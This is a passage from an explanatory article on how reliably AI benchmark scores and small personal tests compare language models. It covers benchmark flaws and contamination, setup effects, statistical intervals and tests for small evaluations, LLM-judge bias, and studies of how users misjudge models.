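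METR found grading too lenient, but it can also be too strict. Before withdrawing its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of them tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. One task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. METR found only one wrongful rejection in the 27 issues it checked. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model struggled with, and broken tasks are more common among those.

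Even the format of an answer can affect the ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its model rankings with those from HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford University. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). It was 0.25 on four others, which require a free-text answer to match a label exactly, probably because the paper and HELM prompted the models differently. The comparison covers only three models, so the exact figures mean little, but the explanation is plausible.

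Contamination was OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. To test for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only one task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the task's description and solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning drew on its training data to identify roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

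The flawed tasks found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. If models can rarely solve them without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most around 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, are broken, and it retracts the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix. Others require details that the prompt leaves out, so a model that passes them has either guessed those details or seen the answer.

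Contamination doesn't always change the order of the models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that work in teams, with some tasks kept private. The public and private tasks put more than nine in ten pairs of the 25 ranked entries in the same order, and scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average. However, the benchmark is new, so its public tasks have had little time to leak.

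The setup used to run a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes both results from ARC Prize, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Astra therefore trailed Fable by almost nine points on equal terms, although comparing its 100% with Fable's 79% would suggest it was well ahead. The 100% does show what Astra can do with software that suits it. A user needs to know which setup is closer to the product they would use.

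*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence for people who use chat apps. Evaluators usually test a model through its API, the connection that lets other programs send it prompts. The researchers sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, five times each through both the API and the chat website. All seven scored lower on the website, by 3.4 points on average. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 4.6 points lower, about the same as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

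Some rankings changed as well. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly below it on the website. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding the hidden instructions that chat apps are thought to use and varying the models' settings, but most of the accuracy gap remained. They couldn't confirm that the websites ran exactly the same versions of the models. They also turned off tools such as web search wherever they could. Most people leave these on, so they might get better answers than either set of scores suggests.

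Evaluators don't always run the same tasks from a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Benchmarks based on real work

Benchmark makers have responded to some of these problems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

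FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a maintainer would merge a model's change, the same standard METR used. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show how fast models improved.

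This progress reduces what some personal evaluations can add. FrontierCode 2.0 now makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, so a programmer who reads that leaderboard already gets some of the information that METR had to pay maintainers for. But both benchmarks judge finished work, and neither measures how well a model performs with a client who explains the job badly or changes their mind halfway through.

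### Evidence in favour of benchmarks

The studies discussed so far mostly measured how far scores fall when people get involved. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people prefer the models that score higher. It compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the judgements of 2,104 paid raters. The raters compared the answers of four Llama 2 chat models with those of GPT-3.5 on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. The prompts covered ordinary requests, such as how to make minestrone or how to word a complaint about a parking space more politely.

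Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. Some of the best predictors were only distantly related to the task, such as the parts of MMLU on nutrition and sociology. However, ratings for help with language and for open questions were unrelated to most benchmarks, and models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse safety ratings.

This result is encouraging for benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence than you might expect from the number of raters, because the study compared only four models. All four belong to one family and differ mainly in size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models in a family are usually better at most things, so almost any two measures of quality would agree. Two unrelated rankings of four models would also match perfectly one time in 24 by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues caution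 that their results may not extend to other models.

There is more evidence on how well benchmarks predict one another. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, a single number per model is enough to reconstruct most of a table of their scores. Factor analysis and related methods find the best such number, called a general factor, and calculate how much of the variation in scores it explains. Psychologists have done this with human test results since 1904, and their general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

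The share is usually higher for language models. Krakauer analysed published scores of models released from 2019 to 2025 and cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a similar analysis of data from Artificial Analysis.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
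| Krakauer, models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for its own collection, though it finds signs of up to three factors. Epoch AI used a simpler measure, rank correlation, and found a median of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks. Correlations were only a little higher within a category (0.79) than between categories (0.68). If results on a user's own work correlate with benchmark scores about as well as the benchmarks correlate with each other, a published ranking will usually be a good guide to how models compare on that work.

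Part of this agreement comes from the passage of time, as it probably did with Willison's pelicans. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period.

The general factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, its share fell to 64% once developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, which were especially good at mathematics and hard science questions. That figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says it isn't conclusive. Other analyses have also found more than one ability in the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier one that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which were only moderately correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores =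 General Capability + Claudiness* names what remains after removing the general factor "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. A user choosing between Claude and a rival of similar overall ability would care mostly about that remainder.

Experiments support Hardt's argument that ImageNet rankings carry over where percentages don't. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, from new pictures, the order of the models stayed nearly the same. Harder pictures lower every model's score, so the percentages depend on which pictures the researchers choose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as Hardt, and *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) finds that the choice of test data affects rankings less than it affects scores.

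*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which summarises Hardt's case, adds that rankings are stable only if all the models have trained on the same data. Language models don't meet this condition, because each developer chooses its own training data. One developer may have included far more material that resembles a particular benchmark, and its model would then rank higher on that benchmark than on anything else.

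Even so, the studies of models in use fit Hardt's argument fairly well. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's lead shrank but did not disappear. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 58 and 57 on the Intelligence Index, and they also scored about the same on the Remote Labor Index, though much lower, at about 21%.

### When a personal test adds information

A leaderboard is much more informative to users when the models' scores are far apart. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings of their seven systems through the API and on the websites. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, so the API ranking was nearly useless for predicting the website ranking.

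The higher-ranked of two models on a leaderboard is more likely to be the better one for a user when the gap between their scores is large. A rough estimate of the odds assumes that results on the user's own tasks correlate with the leaderboard as strongly as Epoch AI's benchmarks correlate with one another (0.73), and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If two models are two standard deviations apart on the leaderboard, which is the distance between a model that beats 84% of the field and one that beats only 16%, the higher-ranked model will be better for the user about 94% of the time. If they are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, this falls to 56%. The odds are probably worse still for models released at about the same time, because the 0.73 correlation is partly due to gaps between release dates.

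Most people would learn little from testing last year's small model against this year's best one to find out which is more capable. Checking whether the small model is good enough for their own tasks may still be worthwhile, because a ranking doesn't show that and a percentage score on someone else's tasks is a poor guide to it. A personal test is much more useful for comparing the top few models on a leaderboard.

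A personal evaluation also has to measure something the leaderboard doesn't. Suppose a programmer collects 30 small bugs from open-source Python projects, sends them to two models through the API and counts how many fixes pass the tests. She has built a small copy of SWE-bench Verified, with more noise and possibly the same contamination. If her result disagrees with the published one, the difference is most likely due to chance.

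A developer choosing between two models would learn more from her own test than from published scores. She could run both models on 30 bugs from her employer's private code, in the editor she uses every day and with her usual instructions. She could describe each bug as briefly as she would to a colleague, allow one round of corrections, and then decide which change she would merge without looking at which model wrote it. This takes longer, and 30 bugs is a small sample. But the result would reflect her kind of code, her habits and her standards, a combination that no published score covers.

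## What a small set of tests can show

A developer tests two models on 20 tasks from her own work. Model A passes 14 and model B passes 11. Another 20 tasks from the same work would probably give different totals, and so might the same 20 on another day, so she needs to know how much of A's lead could be chance. Published evaluations often don't address this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

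### The range around one score

A passed 70% of the tasks, but the developer cares about its true pass rate, the share it would pass if she could test it on an endless supply of similar tasks. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a small number of passes and failures, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. If p is the share of tasks passed, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval is:

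[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For A, the middle of the interval is (0.7 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192, or 66.8%, with a margin of 18.7 points on either side, so A's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The same calculation for B gives 34% to 74%.

Many people use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), called the normal approximation because it assumes that the results of repeated tests would follow a bell curve. For A it gives a plausible range of 50% to 90%. But if A had passed 19 tasks, the formula would give 85% to 105%, and if A had passed all 20, it would give 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both faults in results from a real 20-question test of tool use.

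The formula fails because it estimates the spread of possible results from the observed score alone, and a few lucky answers can make that spread look far too small. A model with a true pass rate of 90% will pass all 20 tasks about 12% of the time. When it does, the normal approximation gives an interval that excludes the true rate, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

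Arawjo compared many more methods while building evalstats, a free software package for small evaluations, released with the paper in September 2026. Some of the data was synthetic, with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. For the rest, he drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the full set as the truth. This is how often three kinds of 95% interval contained the true pass rate:

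| Interval | Synthetic, 15 tasks | Synthetic, 100 tasks | Real, 15 tasks | Real, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |

With 15 tasks, the bootstrap did almost as badly as the normal approximation. It is popular because it seems to assume little, but it repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, so it can't draw a failure that the original sample didn't contain. Jeffreys intervals, a Bayesian method, did about as well as Wilson intervals.

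### Comparing the models task by task

The intervals for A and B overlap, but that doesn't settle whether A is better, because they ignore the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. The developer can use this if she has kept the result for each task:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 9 | 5 |
| A fails | 2 | 4 |

The 13 tasks on which the models had the same result don't show which is better. On the other seven, A won five and B won two. If the models were equally good, each of these seven would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least five heads in seven tosses is 29/128, and doubling it to allow for an equally large lead for B gives p = 0.45. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on another free package, uses the exact test whenever the models disagree on fewer than 25 tasks. Arawjo prefers a slightly less cautious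 variant called mid-p, which gives 0.29 here. Both values are far above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

With seven disagreements, A would have had to win all of them to get below 0.05. With five or fewer, no result could.

To estimate the size of the difference, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary task to each kind of disagreement before calculating the range. This interval runs from A being 12 points worse than B to 40 points better. In Arawjo's tests, the method captured the true difference at least 90% of the time in every scenario, while the ordinary bootstrap captured it only 63% of the time on average on synthetic sets of 15 tasks.

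A p-value of 0.45 means that equal models would produce a lead at least this lopsided 45% of the time, not that there is a 45% chance the models are equal. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can estimate how likely A is to be better, which is what most users want to know. If A's long-run share of wins among the disagreements is assumed beforehand to be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, the 5–2 result makes it about 86% likely that A is better. That assumption is generous for two models with similar published scores, since it makes a huge difference as plausible as a small one.

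### How many tasks a comparison needs

If A really is 15 points better, the developer needs about 115 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are equal. The formula is 7.85 × V ÷ d², where d is the difference, 0.15, and V is the variance of the result on a single task. If each task counts as +1 when only A passes, −1 when only B passes and 0 otherwise, V is the share of tasks on which the models disagree minus d². In the example, that is 0.35 − 0.0225, or 0.3275. If she gave each model a different set of tasks, she would need 160 per model.

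This is a simplified version of the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which also covers repeated runs. Pairing and repeated runs reduce different kinds of noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, since a different 20 might have been easier. Giving both models the same tasks cancels out much of this noise, because an easy set helps both. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same prompt. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces it, but pairing can't remove it, because a lucky answer from A doesn't make B lucky too.

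Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when he used neither technique. Either technique alone reduced this to eight points, and both together reduced it to between two and four.

The next table shows roughly how many tasks are needed to detect differences of other sizes. It assumes that B passes 55% of tasks, that the models disagree on 35%, and that half of the variance is prediction noise, which is a cautious reading of Wang's results.

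| True difference | Different tasks for each model | Same tasks, one run | Same tasks, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,531 | 1,091 | 655 |
| 10 points | 373 | 267 | 161 |
| 15 points | 160 | 115 | 69 |
| 20 points | 86 | 61 | 37 |
| 30 points | 33 | 23 | 14 |

The last row is only a rough guide because the formula relies on the normal approximation. Still, 20 tasks can detect a difference of around 30 points, roughly the gap between a good model and a poor one, but they are unlikely to distinguish two leading models. In the 15-point row, the developer would still need 58 tasks even with an infinite number of runs, because averaging over runs doesn't reduce the data noise that remains after pairing.

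Miller advises against trying to avoid prediction noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can turn uncertain answers into consistent passes or failures, which increases the variation between tasks.

When results for each question aren't published, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two similar models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. At 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance.

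### Tasks that come in groups

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the developer took all 20 from four projects, and a model that succeeds on one task in a project usually succeeds on the rest, she has closer to four independent observations than 20.

In November 2024, Miller, of Anthropic, raised this problem with people who evaluate language models. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate the same question into several languages. Miller recommended the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences that adds the correlations between questions in the same group to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the usual one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

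Bowyer and colleagues responded four months later that the correction still relies on the normal approximation. In their simulations of small tests, the correction produced intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly produced intervals with the right coverage. A user who doesn't want to build such a model can take one task from each project.

Repeated runs of the same task also form a group. If the developer ran each task five times and A passed 70 of the 100 attempts, the Wilson formula with n = 100 would give a range of 60% to 78%. That range is too narrow, because she still has only 20 tasks. She should average the five results for each task, then use the 20 averages as her data.

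### Twenty runs without a failure

Sometimes a user wants to know whether a model ever does something unacceptable, such as deleting a file it was told to keep. Suppose it doesn't do so in 20 runs. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so this rate is about 3/n, or 15% for 20 runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

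For 20 runs, the rule gives 15%, and the exact answer is 13.9%. (The Wilson interval's upper limit is higher, at 16%, because the interval accounts for errors in both directions.) After 20 clean runs, the user therefore can't rule out that the model fails about one time in seven. If it fails once in 100 runs on average, she has an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs. She would need about 300 clean runs to lower the upper limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

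The limit applies only to situations like the ones she tested. If she runs one prompt 300 times, the limit holds for that prompt, but a differently worded request could still fail half the time.

### Who posts their results

Suppose that 1,000 people each compare two equally good models on ten prompts and pick a winner for each prompt. The chance that model A wins at least eight of the ten is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, so about 55 people will see A win decisively, and about 55 will see B do so. One or two people will probably see one model win all ten. If only the people with striking results post them, and A's fans are more active online, a reader may find dozens of reports that A is far better, all from people who tested honestly and made no mistakes.

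The number of reports on each side is more informative if both groups are equally likely to post. If A won 55% of prompts, about 100 people would see it win at least eight, and only 27 would see B do so. A small real advantage can therefore lead to a large majority of enthusiastic posts favoring A, but the "eight out of ten" in each post greatly exaggerates that advantage.

One person can produce the same effect by testing many things and remembering the best. Arawjo had a small model sort support tickets using eight prompts, and found that someone choosing a prompt by its scores on only 20 tickets would pick the wrong one 43% of the time. After correcting for the 28 possible comparisons between pairs of prompts, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples of 20 tickets, but in 97% of samples of 80.

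Leaderboards also involve many comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models, which gave 36 pairs. After correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. He had only the total scores, so comparing the models question by question might have separated more of them. Ranking many models from one user's votes is even harder.

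### Errors by the grader

So far, every pass has been a real pass. If an LLM judge does the grading, it may accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula from 1978 that was devised for imperfect medical tests:

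true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It overstates the pass rate of models whose true rate is below 75% and understates it for those above. If this judge had produced the scores of 14 and 11, the corrected pass rates would be 67% for A and 42% for B. The correction widens the gap from 15 points to 25 because the judge shrinks every true difference to 60% of its size.

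But the uncertainty grows by the same factor. A's margin of error by the simple formula rises from 20 points to 33, even if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly. To estimate those rates, she has to grade some answers herself. Lee and colleagues calculate that with this judge and an observed pass rate of 30%, she would need about 200 hand-graded answers to get an interval narrower than ten points, however many answers the judge graded. With 20 tasks and two models, she has only 40 answers, so she may as well grade them all.

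The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the test as on the hand-graded sample. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 100% because the error rates came from harder items than the ones being scored.

The worst case for a comparison is a judge that treats the two models differently. Suppose A and B each answer 11 of the 20 tasks correctly, and the judge recognises all the correct answers. If it also accepts three of A's nine wrong answers because they are longer, but none of B's, the score will be 14 to 11. Adjusting both models' scores with the same error rates can't correct this.

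A biased judge can produce false differences even when it agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail grading, a strongly biased judge produced a false difference between equal groups 37% of the time when its Cohen's kappa was 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and many researchers call that value "almost perfect". His solution is prediction-powered inference, which uses human grades on a random sample of answers to estimate the judge's bias and then removes it from the full set of scores. In one simulated example, scores from a judge that favored long answers showed no benefit from instructions to write plainly. With 15 human grades for each version, the correction showed that the plain version was 1.4 points better on a 25-point scale. He recommends at least 30 human grades per model, and evalstats doesn't calculate anything from fewer than 15.

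Human graders can be biased too, and the order or label of an answer may sway them.

### The wording of the prompt

The developer typed each task in only one way. *Brittlebench* (2026) ranked six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding typos or extra spaces. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, since even a swap between two nearly tied models counts as a reordering. But adding quotation marks and line breaks reduced the rank correlation with the original order to as little as 0.63, so some of the reorderings were larger.

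An LLM judge's rankings can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a judge rank four models under five wordings of the same instructions. When the judge graded factual answers on SQuAD v2, a reading test, models changed places in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and one model ranked anywhere from first to fourth. On MT-Bench conversations, the order never changed. These results differ too much, and cover too few models, to show how stable a judge will be on someone else's tasks.

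A user can check how much her test depends on wording by writing each task in two or three ways that she might really have typed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures how much each model's score varies between wordings and how closely the rankings agree, and she can do the same. If both models do worse with a terse prompt, the comparison still holds, but if A leads with one wording and B with another, the result depends mostly on the wording. This matters less for a user who always writes in the same style, because that style is part of what she wants to test.

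### A protocol for small tests

For the developer with 20 tasks, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Before running anything, decide what counts as a pass and how large a difference would justify switching. Look up how many tasks that difference requires.
2. Draw the tasks at random from past work, ideally one per project, and don't drop any after seeing the answers.
3. Give both models the same tasks with the same settings. If running a task is cheap and finding new ones is slow, run each one about five times, with some variation in the wording.
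4. Check the answers with code where possible. Otherwise, hide the models' names and grade by hand. If there are too many answers for that, use a judge and hand-grade a random sample of at least 30 for each model.
5. Compare the results task by task. For single runs, use the McNemar test and the Bonett–Price interval. For repeated runs, average each model's results on a task and use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Arawjo recommends for scores that aren't simply pass or fail.
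6. When posting the result, give the number of tasks, the number won by each model, and how many other models or prompts were tried.

If the interval is too wide for her to decide, she can add new tasks and report on the full set. She shouldn't check after every task and stop as soon as A is significantly ahead, because repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely.

### When a few tests are enough

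A small set of tests can detect a large difference between models. If A passes 18 of 20 tasks and B passes 6, and B never passes a task that A fails, all 12 disagreements favour A and p is 0.0005. Six tasks are enough for a significant result if A passes all of them and B fails all of them. Differences this large are common when a user compares an old model with a new one, or tries a kind of task that one model can't do at all.

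A single success can also be informative if it is very unlikely to be luck. Wang gives the example of a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. The same applies on a smaller scale when a model fixes a bug that a whole team has failed to fix for a month, provided the fix wasn't already online.

Some users can reject a model after one failure. A law firm that can't tolerate invented citations, for example, needs only one confirmed case, though it should first check that the model, not a connected search tool, caused the error. Approving a model takes more testing, because 20 documents without an invented citation are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

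The consequences of a wrong choice matter too. If A and B cost the same and the developer can easily switch back, she may as well use A, since she has to pick one and A is more likely to be better. If A costs twice as much, a 14–11 result is a poor reason to pay for it, and she would do better to collect another hundred tasks first.

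## Controlled experiments on users' judgements

A larger sample doesn't help a user whose judgement errs in the same direction every time. If she grades model A's answers generously because she has read that it is brilliant, testing it on 200 tasks instead of 20 will only make her more confident in the wrong result. Researchers have studied several errors of this kind: believing a model's reputation, misremembering how long work took, and changing standards halfway through. They have also measured how much the verdict depends on whose standards the judge applies.

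### A model described as better or worse than it is

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 people in the US through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Before starting, they saw a page with a model's name, its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third saw a description of a better model from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 could believe it was GPT-5. The rest saw a description of a worse model from the same company.

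The participants used the model to recreate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. They had to spend at least five minutes on each task, and the best entry for each won $10. They rated the model before and after the session, and GPT-5 graded the finished work. These were the average ratings before use:

| Description on the page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
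|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations on usefulness and 0.66 on intelligence. With a gap of 0.66, a randomly chosen oversold participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen undersold one about 68% of the time. The evidence for a difference in intelligence ratings is strong (p = 0.0009). The evidence for usefulness is weaker, because its p-value of 0.029 isn't corrected for the paper's six comparisons between groups. According to the paper's description of the procedure, participants also answered the first questionnaire before seeing the page, in which case the page couldn't have caused either difference. The description is probably wrong about the order, since random assignment alone would very rarely produce such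 a large gap in intelligence ratings.

After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap had narrowed but not closed. This is their main evidence that users "are still rating the pitch", but they don't give the size of the remaining gap or test whether chance could explain it. They show that ratings changed more when the description was further from the truth, but this would also happen if use had removed the description's effect entirely, because the people who started with the highest ratings would then lower them the most.

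The design offers some support for this conclusion. Two thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest model in its family, and none were using the strongest. In the undersold group, two thirds were using the strongest and none the weakest. If the final ratings had reflected the models' actual strength, the oversold group should have given lower ratings than the undersold group. The lasting effect is therefore plausible, though less certain than the effect on first impressions.

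The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used. Each step up in the model's true tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which chance could explain (p = 0.276). That estimate has a margin of error of about 0.24, so the description may still have had a modest effect.

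Morabito and colleagues also looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the rating change rises when the predictor rises by one:

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
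| Change in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality is statistically significant, but all the others are (p < 0.001). This is weak evidence that users don't notice quality, because the quality scores were noisy. Three people who graded a sample of the work had an average correlation of only 0.30 with one another, and GPT-5's scores matched theirs no better. Participants also had little difference in quality to notice. The model's true tier explained only about 7% of the variation in quality, and it made no measurable difference on the picture task, where DALL-E 3 drew every picture. Expectations and confidence are the participants' own opinions from the same session, so their correlation with the ratings is unsurprising.

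The paper also attributes differences in participants' behaviour to how the model was described. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, while undersold participants wrote longer ones that built on the model's ideas. But most of the oversold group had a weak model, so they may have been asking again after poor answers.

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to "the preference data driving public leaderboards" such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Their experiment doesn't support this. Arena voters choose between two answers without seeing which models wrote them, so a name or launch announcement can't influence their choice unless they recognise a model's style. The participants in the experiment saw a name and used only one model. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the models' identities, but note that this fails when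 users can work them out from the answers. Their result applies much better to an ordinary vibe test, in which the user knows which model she is trying and has probably read about it first.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Many programmers care most about whether AI speeds up their work. Hiding a model's name can't help answer this, because they always know whether they are using AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5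 or 3.7 Sonnet.

They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Here is the effect of AI on the time taken, as different groups estimated it and as the trial measured it:

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

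The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so AI may have slowed the programmers only slightly. Even then, their estimate would still have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

The programmers could judge time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The measured times came from their own records, which they filled in after each task, so the same people who recorded longer times with AI concluded at the end that it had made them faster. To answer the final question, they had to imagine how long each AI-assisted task would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed.

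Screen recordings show that programmers working with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and some of their time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier, though the trial didn't test this.

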